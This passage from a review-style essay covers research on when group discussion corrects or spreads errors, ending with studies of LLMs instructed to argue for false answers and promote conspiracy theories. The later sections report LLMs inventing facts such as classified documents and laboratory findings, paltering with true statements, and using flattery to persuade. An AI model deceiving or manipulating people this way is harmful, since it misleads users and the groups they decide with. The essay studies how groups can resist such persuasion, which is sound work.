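After the vote, the honest members rated the spies as slightly less trustworthy than they rated each other, but only in the groups where the spies had failed. Suspicion may have protected these groups, but the outcome may also have caused some of the suspicion. Dunbar and colleagues also looked at who changed the direction of the conversation. In four of the ten successful deceptions they examined, an honest member was the first to favor the weak candidate, and the spies only had to agree. Listeners are less likely to suspect an argument that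 an honest colleague has already made.

### Mixed and like-minded groups on immigration

People can also mislead a group without lying, if they believe something false that fits their politics. Members who disagree about politics might correct each other's errors or defend their own more stubbornly. Himmelroos and Rapeli (2020), in *Can Deliberation Reduce Political Misperceptions?*, studied this with 207 adults from around Turku in Finland. The organizers placed supporters and opponents of immigration in 26 small groups, some mixed and some like-minded, which talked for about three hours with trained facilitators.

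Before and after the event, participants estimated the monthly integration assistance paid to unemployed immigrants (750 euros) and the unemployment rate among immigrants (27 percent). Nobody gave them either figure. Individual estimates of the assistance were initially wrong by almost 300 euros on average, and this error shrank by almost 30 euros. Estimates of unemployment became no more accurate.

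The error on assistance shrank most clearly among supporters of immigration in mixed groups. Himmelroos and Rapeli suggest that diverse groups are particularly good at correcting misperceptions, but their data do not show this. The changes in the subgroups did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.93), so mixed groups may have had no advantage. Neither kind of group made significantly larger errors afterward.

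The researchers also attribute the improvement entirely to deliberation, because participants never received the correct answers. But participants made their first estimates before a factual briefing on immigration, which could itself have improved their later estimates. No comparison group received the briefing without deliberating. The researchers reviewed about a fifth of the transcripts and found that people had mostly discussed the facts in general terms, such as whether immigrants received too much assistance. Groups that never discussed the amount of assistance were unlikely to correct anyone's estimate of it.

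### Which comparisons the groups pass

None of these experiments made all four of the comparisons needed to rule out the simpler explanations for a group's success. Their results on the ones they did make are mixed:

| Study | Passed | Failed or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Burdea and Woon | Members' own first ratings; a silent vote overall and on hard statements | A silent vote on easy statements |
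| Carbone and colleagues | For false news, members' own first ratings and, narrowly, a second attempt alone | Both comparisons for true news |
| Stanford experiment | None, although groups beat individuals | A silent vote |
| Klein and Epley | A silent vote | Members' own first judgments, once they had formed them alone |
| Hamlin and colleagues, without live discussion | Members' own first judgments | A second attempt alone |
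| Himmelroos and Rapeli | Members' own first estimates, on one question of two | The average of the first estimates |

The comparison with the best member is missing because it means little for a single true-or-false question. If five people answer by tossing coins, at least one will be right 97 percent of the time, but nobody could tell which one to follow. A fair test would identify the most accurate member over many questions. National Law Review reports that Klein and Epley's groups did not gain their advantage by finding and following their best lie-spotter, but that does not show that the groups outperformed that person.

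Differences in how often individuals were right may explain the conflicting results on silent votes. At Stanford and on the easy statements in Pittsburgh, individuals were right about 76 or 77 percent of the time. Voting alone works very well at that level, and discussion can easily do more harm by making judgments less independent than it does good by correcting errors. On lies and on the medium statements, individuals did little better than chance, so voting added almost nothing and discussion had more room to help. On the hard statements, where most people were wrong, voting lowered accuracy and discussion helped most.

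This pattern would be difficult to turn into advice about when to talk and when to vote because, as Burdea and Woon point out, their measure of difficulty requires knowing the correct answers in advance. A group that feels sure of its answer may be facing an easy question or a hard one that nearly everyone gets wrong.

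## How discussion spreads errors

People tend to be more confident in an answer that most others would also give, whether or not it is right. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) illustrates this with capital cities. The more confident of two people is probably right if they disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong if they disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

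Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, thinks this happens because people answer such questions by recalling a few clues, and feel confident if the clues agree. People with similar experience recall much the same clues, and on some questions most of those clues are misleading. Someone thinking about Australia, for instance, may remember a lot about Sydney and hardly anything about Canberra.

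A group that follows its most confident member should therefore do better than individuals on most questions and worse on misleading ones. Koriat first tested this without discussion. Students judged alone which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger. He then matched them into simulated pairs and took the more confident answer from each pair. On items most people got right, this answer was correct 86 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the better member of the pair. On items most people got wrong, it was correct only 20 percent of the time, worse than either member alone.

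### Pairs who talk each other into a mistake

A real partner might raise doubts that a simulated one cannot. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat (2015) tested this with 80 students in pairs, who judged whether statements about geography were true. One false statement was that Lima, Peru, is west of Miami, Florida. Many people believe this because they picture South America directly below North America, but most of it lies farther east.

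The students judged the statements alone, then discussed each one with their partner until they agreed, and finally judged them all alone again. They were right this often:

| | Alone | As a pair | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 statements that most people got right | 79% | 89% | 83% |
| 7 statements that most people got wrong | 34% | 21% | 26% |

Discussion made the students more accurate on the first kind of statement and less accurate on the second, but more confident on both. On the misleading statements, their average confidence rose from 80 to 85 on a scale from 50 to 100, while their private accuracy fell by eight points.

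Confidence explains only part of this. When partners disagreed, the more confident one prevailed 65 percent of the time, and only 58 percent in a similar experiment with irregular lines. Koriat calculated that if the pairs in both experiments had always followed the more confident partner, they would have been right on 31 percent of the misleading items, slightly less than the 34 percent for individuals. The real pairs did significantly worse than the calculated 31 percent. He suggests that the arguments themselves were partly responsible, because each partner contributed different clues from the same misleading set.

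One student, for example, argued that a line was longer because it had more segments. A partner could count the segments and confirm that the line had more, but a line with more segments isn't necessarily longer. People can check each other's reasons carefully and still reach the wrong answer if they don't notice that a true reason is weak evidence for that answer.

The geography experiment used only seven misleading statements and had no control group of students who answered three times without talking. Koriat notes, however, that accuracy changes little when people repeat such tasks. He also dropped two statements he had expected to mislead people, because most students got them right the first time. This probably did not cause the decline in accuracy, since selecting statements for their low first scores would, if anything, make later scores look better.

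Burdea and Woon found the opposite with political statements that most people got wrong. Students voted on these more accurately after a chat. Their groups had five members, however, and if a third of people are right, at least one member is right in 87 percent of groups of five but only 56 percent of pairs. Also, someone who doubts a political claim may remember a relevant fact, while someone who doubts that Lima is west of Miami may have only a vague mental map.

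One possible remedy is to follow the less confident person. In Koriat's simulated pairs, this raised accuracy on the misleading items from 20 to 32 percent, still worse than guessing at random. It would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, so a group would need to know which kind it was facing. The British Psychological Society reports that Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist at the University of Basel, asked whether any cues could reveal this in advance. A group with such a cue would do better to reject the confident answer, since on a question with two options the other one must be right.

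Evidence from outside the conversation is more useful. Koriat points out that the students could have used an opisometer, a small wheel for measuring curves, to find the longer line, and an atlas would have settled the question about Lima. But people who have just agreed with someone may be less willing to look for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes research by Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller in which people who made judgments with a partner were more confident and took less input from others. According to Minson, this cancelled out any advantage pairs had over individuals.

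### One person against a unanimous group

Koriat's students gave each other reasons, but in the experiments that the American psychologist Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), people went along with wrong answers that nobody had given a reason for. Each subject joined a group of six to eight people who were secretly working for Asch. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line, and the subject answered second to last. On some trials, all the others gave the same wrong answer.

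In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) report that Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers on 36.8 percent of these trials. A meta-analysis of 44 close replications found an average of 25 percent. Most subjects in those studies were male students in the United States, so Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the campus of the University of Bern. Each subject sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of the ten trials. On average, subjects answered about two of those six trials incorrectly (33 percent).

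These results seem to conflict with those of Claidière and colleagues, whose participants did not switch answers when they learned only what a majority of strangers had said. But Asch's subjects had to disagree aloud with people sitting beside them, and some may have known the right answer but kept quiet to avoid standing out. In a real discussion, the group would lose the information they withheld, and anyone else with private doubts would wrongly conclude that nobody shared them.

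The best-known remedy is an ally who also disagrees with the group. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) describes a variation in which all the confederates first answered correctly, then switched to wrong answers one after another. Subjects could stay independent as long as one other person still disagreed with the group, but they conformed more often once they lost their last partner. The ally did not have to explain anything. The effect of an ally may be one reason groups sometimes adopt a correct answer only if two members have it.

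Paying people for correct answers also helps, but less reliably. Franzen and Mader offered randomly chosen subjects a financial reward for accuracy, and their error rate was 25 percent, compared with 33 percent for subjects without the reward. Earlier studies found conflicting effects of money. In one by Bhanot and Williamson, 391 people answered trivia questions online while seeing the most popular answer to each, and rewards made them choose that answer more often. This is sensible for someone who doesn't know the answer, since the popular answer is often right. Rewards may therefore encourage people to trust their own judgment when they can see the answer for themselves and to rely on others when they can't.

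Anonymity doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In an early experiment by Crutchfield, people read a statement that free speech is a privilege a society may suspend when it feels threatened. Only 19 percent of those who judged alone agreed, compared with 58 percent of those who answered anonymously under group pressure. Franzen and Mader found a conformity rate of 38 percent on political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power.

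The effect of social pressure is harder to isolate in a conversation, because the people who apply it also give reasons. Mallinson and Hatemi studied this in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, using a local political issue and 58 participants. After 30 to 45 minutes of face-to-face discussion, 38 percent changed their opinion, compared with 8 percent in a control condition where people read information that contradicted their view. The difference could reflect social pressure, but people in a discussion, unlike readers, can also ask questions and hear arguments that address their particular doubts.

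### Facts that nobody mentions

An ally can help someone who already knows the right answer, but sometimes nobody in the group knows it because each member has only some of the facts. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, in which the best option becomes clear only when members pool the facts they hold privately.

Suppose that three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, have to choose between two options. Option A has six advantages and option B has three, all equally important. Each person knows two of A's advantages, which nobody else knows, and all three of B's:

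| | Known advantages of A | Known advantages of B | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 and 2 | 7, 8 and 9 | B |
| Ben | 3 and 4 | 7, 8 and 9 | B |
| Carla | 5 and 6 | 7, 8 and 9 | B |
| All three together | 1 to 6 | 7, 8 and 9 | A |

A silent vote would be unanimous for B. If they told each other everything they knew, they would all choose A.

However, the facts about B are more likely to come up. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact that only Ana knows then has a 30 percent chance of coming up, but one that all three know has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. On average, the group will hear about two of B's three advantages and fewer than two of A's six.

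Ana needs to hear at least two of the four facts that the others know about A before A looks better to her than B. The chance of this is

1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.35.

People also tend to argue for the option they prefer. If everyone starts out favoring B and this halves the chance of mentioning a fact about A to 15 percent, Ana's chance of coming to prefer A falls to about 11 percent. Her chance is even lower if hearing B's advantages repeated sways her.

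In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) proposed both of these biases and ran the first well-known test of them. They asked students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president, first alone and then in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good qualities, and B and C had four each. Each candidate also had four bad ones.

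In some groups, every member read everything about the candidates. In the others, each member read only two of A's good qualities but all four of his bad ones. In some of these groups, the descriptions made B look best to everyone. In the rest, they favored B for two members and C for the other two. The members of each group still had all the information between them, and the researchers warned everyone that other members might know things they did not.

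Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 percent chose A, compared with only 18 percent of the 38 groups with scattered information. In 52 of the 56 groups, the winner had started with the most support or tied for it, so discussion hardly changed the outcome that a vote would have produced.

Before and after the discussion, the students also listed what they remembered about the candidates. If the groups with scattered information had pooled their facts, members should have learned about the winner's faults, many of which only one of them had read about. Instead they recalled more of his good qualities, most of which they had all known from the start.

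Stasser and Titus expected the groups split between B and C to do better, because members who disagree might examine the evidence more thoroughly. But only two of 17 such groups chose A, compared with five of the 21 in which everyone had been steered toward B, a difference that chance could explain. All seven groups that chose A had at least two members who had preferred him from the start. Given how many students preferred A before talking, about nine of the 38 groups should have had at least two such members by chance. So there is little sign that any group discovered A's merits through discussion.

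Candidate A was "best" only according to other students' ratings of each quality, so a group with different tastes could reasonably have chosen somebody else. But most of the fully informed groups chose A, so different tastes cannot explain the gap.

Later research has produced similar findings. *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, who found that groups often fail to share what individual members know and tend to keep the option most members preferred beforehand. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

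A remedy therefore has to bring out private facts. In the example, if each private fact had a 60 percent chance of coming up, Ana's chance of preferring A would rise to 82 percent. One method is to have a devil's advocate argue against the option the group favors. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did this made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may be smaller when the information is more heavily stacked against the best option. That would make sense, because an advocate can attack B without knowing most of the reasons to choose A. Researchers have also tried using LLM facilitators to draw out what members know.

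### Like-minded groups

Private facts can also strengthen the view that a group already holds. Stasser and Titus give an example with seven arguments for A and four for B. All three members know the four arguments for B and four of those for A, and each knows a different fifth argument for A. Everyone starts by preferring A by five arguments to four. If they share everything, they prefer it by seven to four.

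This is one explanation of group polarization. All three people in the example learned new arguments for A and adjusted their opinions accordingly, so none of them reasoned badly. The problem arises when people have heard mostly one side. Another group might know seven different arguments for B and only four for A, and its members would become more convinced of B in the same way.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Members of the same group also came to agree more closely. The shift appeared even in anonymous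 statements, so people were not just saying what the rest of their group wanted to hear.

These questions are partly about values, and the experiment could not measure whether anyone's opinion became more accurate. But the two cities moved in opposite directions, so if an issue has a best answer on the liberal-conservative scale, at least one city must have moved away from it.

Discussion can also push opinions in one direction without any political divide. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. After deliberating, juries awarded systematically more money than their median member had favored beforehand. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry," meaning it is easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one.

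This finding conflicts with Mercier and Claidière's report that discussion shifted people's answers about compensation, such as for a finger lost at work, no more than thinking alone did. The jury study deserves more weight here because it had many more groups and focused on awards of money. It suggests that an argument can win because it is easier to make, even when no fact supports it over the alternative.

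There is only weak evidence for the usual remedy, which is to mix people with different views. An experiment with only like-minded groups cannot show that mixed groups would have done better. In Himmelroos and Rapeli's study of Finns discussing immigration, mixed groups had no clear advantage, although trained facilitators may have prevented some harm in the like-minded groups. Schkade and colleagues predict that like-minded groups elsewhere will also polarize unless organizers introduce "safeguards and careful procedures."

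### Witnesses who compare memories

Witnesses sometimes discuss an event with each other before anyone interviews them. If one witness to an accident mistakenly says the car was blue, another may adopt the detail and later be unable to tell whether she saw it or heard it. An investigator who hears both accounts may then take their agreement as confirmation.

Suppose each of two witnesses has a 10 percent chance of wrongly remembering a blue car. If they never talk, both will make that mistake only 1 percent of the time, so their agreement is good evidence. If the second witness always adopts what the first one says, both will make it 10 percent of the time, and the second account adds no evidence.

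Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues that tested how easily people give in to other witnesses. Ninety participants had to identify a man in a lineup and describe male figures, while two confederates gave the same wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 if they ranked among the most accurate 12 percent. This reward cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. So a witness who saw someone only briefly may rely more on others if she badly wants to be right.

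The participants answered in front of the confederates, so the experiment does not show whether their memories changed or they just went along with the others. Researchers would have to question them again later, in private. Koriat did this with his geography statements, and the students were still less accurate alone than they had been before talking. But those statements tested general knowledge, not memories of an event.

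Some people may be more easily influenced than others. Franzen and Mader cite a study of female Japanese students in which those with low self-esteem more often conformed to another witness. But in their own line-judging experiment, they found no convincing link between conformity and self-esteem, intelligence or most of the other traits they measured.

An investigator can prevent some of the damage by recording each witness's account before the witnesses talk to each other. This keeps the accounts independent, so agreement between them is still evidence that they are accurate, though it doesn't improve anyone's memory. It may also make the witnesses worse at reasoning together later. In Klein and Epley's experiments on lie detection, groups did better than individuals only if they talked before members had reached their own conclusions.

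### How these groups differ from the successful ones

Most people get both the bat-and-ball problem and the statement about Lima wrong. Discussion helps people solve the bat-and-ball problem, but Koriat's pairs got worse on statements like the one about Lima. A group can overcome an error that most members share if somebody can prove the right answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, adding up the prices is proof enough. A student who correctly says that Lima is east of Miami can't prove it to her partner unless one of them has a map.

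When nobody can prove the answer, group members who make different mistakes can still correct each other, or at least notice that something is wrong. If they all make the same mistake, each new speaker is likely to add another reason for it. The Colorado groups were especially poorly placed to correct themselves because they discussed issues that nobody could settle by proof, and few people present would argue for the other side.

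Proof also doesn't help a group if the person who has it keeps quiet. A ruler would have settled every disagreement about line lengths in Asch's experiment, but a subject who saw the right answer and repeated the majority's gave the others no reason to measure.

Hidden profiles are harder to explain this way, because groups have solved the Wason card task even when no member had the right answer at first. In that task, though, members have all the information they need, so they can test any proposed answer against the rule and find out if it is wrong. Ana, Ben and Carla can check everything they have said about B without finding a mistake, because B really does have three advantages, and they can't tell from the discussion that they are missing four facts about A.

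According to Mercier, common incentives and disagreement make discussion useful. The groups that Stasser and Titus split between B and C appear to have had both. Their disagreement did not help because it was between two inferior candidates, and members could defend either one without mentioning what they knew about A.

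## Whether discussion can stop a false argument made by an AI

Groups do worst when most members share a mistake and nobody can prove it wrong. An AI could put a group in that position by persuading its members one at a time before they meet. The harm depends on how often the AI persuades a single person and on whether the people it fails to persuade can show the others why the argument is wrong.

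### How often false AI arguments persuade one person

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The choices were day 9, which is correct, and day 5. After answering alone, participants discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each and then answered those five again. The advisor was an LLM instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to say false things.

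The third experiment was the hardest test for the LLM. In the fifth conversation, it argued against the correct answer that each participant had been surest of, with an average confidence of 95 percent. In the four earlier conversations, it had argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The share who gave up their correct answer in the fifth conversation was:

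| | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers became wary of an advisor that had misled them. Without this feedback, people were persuaded 38 or 48 percent of the time, depending on the advisor's record, a difference that chance could explain. When the LLM displayed only an answer, with no conversation, it persuaded fewer than 20 percent of the people who received no feedback, so most of the persuasion seems to have come from the conversation.

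The LLM persuaded people much more easily when they were unsure. In another experiment without feedback, the fifth conversation was about a question on which participants had little confidence, and about 89 percent of them adopted the LLM's answer. The LLM was no more successful when its answer was true than when it was false.

Jones and colleagues also pooled their four experiments to look for a truth advantage, the extra success a persuader has when arguing for a true claim. They estimate an advantage of about one percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident in their first answer, and about 17 points for people who were 90 percent confident. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is plausible because someone who knows little about a question is less able to test an argument about it.

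The participants had no financial reason to be accurate, few people have strong feelings about the questions, and the researchers measured answers immediately afterward. The effects might be smaller or shorter-lived when people care about the outcome.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. In the first study, which used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9 points. The researchers used conspiracy theories as examples of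 claims with little evidence behind them, though some conspiracy theories are true.

Participants also rated the model's arguments as stronger, and said they had learned more, when the model promoted the theory than when it debunked it, possibly because they had chosen theories they found partly credible and the debunking model had to contradict them. People who join a discussion after talking to a model that promotes a theory may therefore feel well informed.

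LLMs can also match skilled human persuaders. Jones and colleagues cite research by Hackenburg and others in which LLMs changed political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and expert debaters. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83 percent of conversations and with another participant in 65 percent.

### Five people who have heard the same argument

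Suppose an AI makes a false argument, in separate conversations, to five people who will later make a decision together. The numbers in this example are assumptions, not measurements. Each person has a 30 percent chance of seeing through the argument, independently of the others, and otherwise believes it. The five then talk without the AI.

One person deciding alone would be right 30 percent of the time. A group would be right 83 percent of the time if one person who sees the flaw can convince the rest (truth wins), 47 percent if it takes two (truth-supported wins), and 16 percent if it takes a majority (majority wins). Discussion could therefore nearly triple the chance of a right answer or cut it almost in half, depending on how easily a person who sees the flaw can show it to the others.

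Experiments without AI suggest that how often correct members persuade their group varies a great deal by task. Correct members almost always prevailed on the puzzle about Paul and Linda. On Massolo and Traversi's syllogisms, a single correct member prevailed in only three of 11 groups, and two correct members prevailed in 14 of 23. If one or two correct members of the model's five-person group prevailed at these syllogism rates, and three or more always prevailed, the group would be right about 45 percent of the time.

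The results also depend on how persuasive the AI is:

| Chance that each person sees through the argument | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | under 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% | 16% |
| 52% | 97% | 84% | 54% |

The top row roughly matches the experiment with unsure participants, where about one in ten resisted the LLM. The bottom row matches the people who had been confident and right, had an advisor that was always wrong, and received no feedback. Of these people, 52 percent kept their answer.

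But some of the 52 percent who kept their answer may just have been stubborn, without seeing what was wrong with the argument against it. A stubborn member still counts toward a majority but gives the others no reason to change their minds, so "truth wins" applies only to members who can explain the flaw. The figure of 30 percent would fit these participants if a little over half of those who resisted could explain the flaw.

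Choosing its members well could help a group catch a false argument, though expertise may not be the best criterion. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowing more about physics, logic or probability were not. This is only a correlation, and self-rating is a poor measure of expertise, but enjoying effortful thinking could plausibly help, because finding the mistake in a long, fluent argument takes effort.

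### When members make the same mistake

The model's least realistic assumption is that each person succeeds or fails independently of the others. If all five people hear the same argument and only some kinds of knowledge reveal its flaw, people with a similar education will tend to all see the flaw or all miss it. In the extreme case, where either all five see it or none does, the group is right 30 percent of the time under every rule, and discussion does not improve its accuracy.

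A less extreme case is more plausible. On some questions the false answer may be easy to expose, and on others nearly impossible. Jones and colleagues found large differences of this kind. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the sourdough starter would reach half its size on day 5, it gave up and conceded in 54 percent of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions it never conceded. Suppose, then, that each person has a 60 percent chance of seeing the flaw on half of the questions and no chance on the other half. The average is still 30 percent, but the group's results change:

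| | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question, independently | 83% | 47% | 16% |
| 60% on half the questions, 0% on the rest | 49% | 46% | 34% |
| All five see the flaw or none does | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Shared errors weaken "truth wins" the most, because it relies on at least one person getting the answer right when the others get it wrong. If nobody in the group has a chance of answering a question correctly, adding more people like them does not help.

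Consulting different AI systems may not prevent this. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six LLMs, each from a different company, and found no significant overall differences in how the models changed people's views. The study did not test attempts to mislead people, so it does not show that the models would all make the same false argument. But people who get the same answer from two chatbots may not have two independent opinions.

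People may still treat agreement among AIs as evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs and found that they relied too heavily on panels that largely agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, much as an ally did in Asch's experiments, while wide disagreement confused people. Small panels made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further.

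Group members misled by the same AI argument could take their agreement as confirmation, as could jurors who have all heard the same mistaken expert witness. A group can guard against this by asking where each person's opinion came from before counting how many people share it.

### Claims that nobody at the table can check

Reasoning can expose a conclusion that doesn't follow, but it cannot show that a laboratory result is invented. In the study by Costello and colleagues, one participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior rose from 49 to 99 percent after a conversation with an AI. The AI told the participant about classified documents and said independent laboratories had found barium, aluminum and strontium in air samples. Friends who heard this could ask which laboratories these were and how anyone knows the metals came from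 aircraft, but they would have to look up the answer to the first question.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, LLMs made at least one false statement in 94 percent of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7 percent when they argued for a right one. A group with internet access could check these statements, and finding a single invented fact may discredit the whole argument. But false statements could also mislead a group that reasons well, because an argument can be logically valid and still rest on a false premise.

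Looking things up may not be enough either, because much of what an AI says in support of a false claim can be true. Costello and colleagues used another AI to rate the accuracy of 95,705 claims from the models. When the model without safeguards promoted a conspiracy theory, about 20 percent of its claims scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 10 percent when it debunked one. The models averaged about 40 claims per conversation, so a group checking a whole conversation might have to find about eight bad ones.

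In a third study, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in the conspiracy theories rose by only 4.8 points when the model argued for them, but still fell by 11.2 points when it argued against them. The model failed to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began by supporting the theory and ended by arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

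A group that checked each fact might weaken a false argument in a similar way, although nobody in this study discussed the theories with other people. The argument would probably keep some of its effect. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model that promoted a theory raised belief by 8 to 13 points, depending on the study. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. It can do this by leaving out context or by placing two true facts side by side so that they seem connected.

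A group can discover that an AI invented a laboratory, but it can't catch a paltering argument this way, because paltering misleads using only true statements. Someone has to supply what the AI left out, so the task is more like a hidden profile, in which members must pool information that only some of them have, than a logic puzzle.

Facts seem to matter just as much when an AI argues for the truth. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of an AI that tried to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The version that could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments was much less effective than the rest. Roughly halving the messages' length did not detectably weaken the effect, and neither did telling people that the AI would try to persuade them. If people correct each other in the same way, general skepticism will achieve little in a discussion unless somebody brings a relevant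 fact. The result also gives some reason to doubt that warning a group about an AI's intentions would protect it from a false argument, though the AI in this study was arguing for the truth.

### An AI that prepares people for objections

A more capable AI could do harm without persuading anyone new. In the five-person model, there is a 36 percent chance that exactly one member sees the flaw. If the AI has already given the other four an answer to her objection, she may fail to convince them. Let s be the probability that a lone member convinces the others, and assume that two members always can. The group's chance of being right is then

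P = 0.47 + 0.36 × s.

If s falls from 1 to 0, the group's chance falls from 83 to 47 percent, even though each person is still just as likely to see the flaw.

Some evidence suggests that newer models defend false claims more consistently. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6 percent of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer to a question that the researchers later reused. GPT-5 never conceded in the 702 conversations of the fourth experiment. It also made misleading statements more often when arguing for a false answer, in 84 percent of conversations compared with 66 percent. The researchers cite an earlier experiment by Khan and others in which better debaters had a weaker truth advantage, at least when a debater had no opponent.

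It is less clear that AI systems are good at anticipating objections. LLMs that argued for false answers more often acknowledged the other person's view, for instance by saying they understood why someone might hold it, but conversations with such acknowledgments ended in persuasion less often. This does not show that acknowledging an objection backfires, because the LLMs may have done so when the person was already resisting. Their success was more strongly associated with flattery, which doesn't help a person answer a colleague who points out a mistake.

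Researchers could test whether an AI can protect its argument from later discussion by asking it to persuade people who know they will have to defend their answer to a group. They could then compare an AI that answers likely objections in advance with one that does not.

### Reasons to expect discussion to help

If the flaw is easy to demonstrate, a group needs few members who can find it. Under truth wins, a group of five has a 50 percent chance of reaching the right answer when each member independently has only a 13 percent chance of seeing through the argument. Discussion could then counteract quite a persuasive AI.

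The false argument is also harder to defend once the AI leaves, because the AI was its best advocate. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI's messages were about four times as long as those of human persuaders and used mathematics far more often. In the final conversations, GPT-5 persuaded 63 percent of people when it argued for a false answer, compared with 33 percent for human persuaders. A person who has been misled may not remember enough of the AI's argument to repeat it, let alone answer questions about it.

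However, the figure for human persuaders probably understates how well people spread errors. Many of those persuaders had to argue for answers they didn't believe, and they were especially bad at defending false ones. A group member misled by an AI argues sincerely. Persuaders who argued for their own first answer succeeded in 43 percent of cases when it was false and 56 percent when it was true, a difference that chance could explain. An AI hadn't just explained the question to them, so a misled group member might do better than 43 percent.

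People who are confident in the right answer are also harder to mislead than people who are right but unsure. According to the same pooled estimates, an LLM arguing for a false answer persuaded about 82 percent of people who were 50 percent confident in the right answer, but 60 percent of those who were 90 percent confident. If a group includes one confidently correct person, she therefore has a fair chance of still holding the right answer after hearing the LLM's argument. She is also more likely to speak up than someone who is unsure.

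A group would still often go wrong by following its most confident member on confidence alone, because 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong before the AI said anything. The researchers had chosen difficult questions, so this share would be lower on ordinary ones.

Discussion might also replace some of the missing feedback. Even without feedback, participants in one experiment reported fewer errors from an advisor that had always been right than from one that had not. They seem to have noticed something about the advisor's reliability without acting on it. If several people in a group admit to doubts about an AI, they may take those doubts more seriously than each would alone. A member who knows the answer to one question can also tell the others that the AI got it wrong, which may make them more careful about its other claims. Learning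 the correct answers did make participants warier of a consistently wrong advisor, but those answers came from the experimenters, whom participants had no reason to doubt. Jones and colleagues call for research on whether less authoritative feedback also works.

Beliefs that people have just acquired from an AI may not be firm. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and had another AI correct its false claims in detail. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first study, to about six points below its starting level, and by 14.6 points in the second, to about three points below.

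Colleagues in a discussion would find it harder to correct a false belief this way. The correcting AI knew which claims were false, had the relevant facts at hand and spoke to people who had just learned that they had been deceived. It also corrected them straight away, before they had defended the theory to anyone. Someone who has spent a week telling friends about chemtrails may be less willing to drop the idea. Still, the result suggests that people can be persuaded out of a false belief after an AI has convinced them of it.

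### Groups that discussed an AI's answer

Two experiments tested what groups do with advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and they point in different directions.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, came close to testing the question directly. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles. Twenty-two students worked individually with an AI, and 24 worked in six groups of four. Everyone first answered each puzzle alone. Some groups then saw the AI's answer, with an explanation, and discussed it for two minutes. The other groups discussed the puzzle for one minute before seeing the AI's answer and one minute after.

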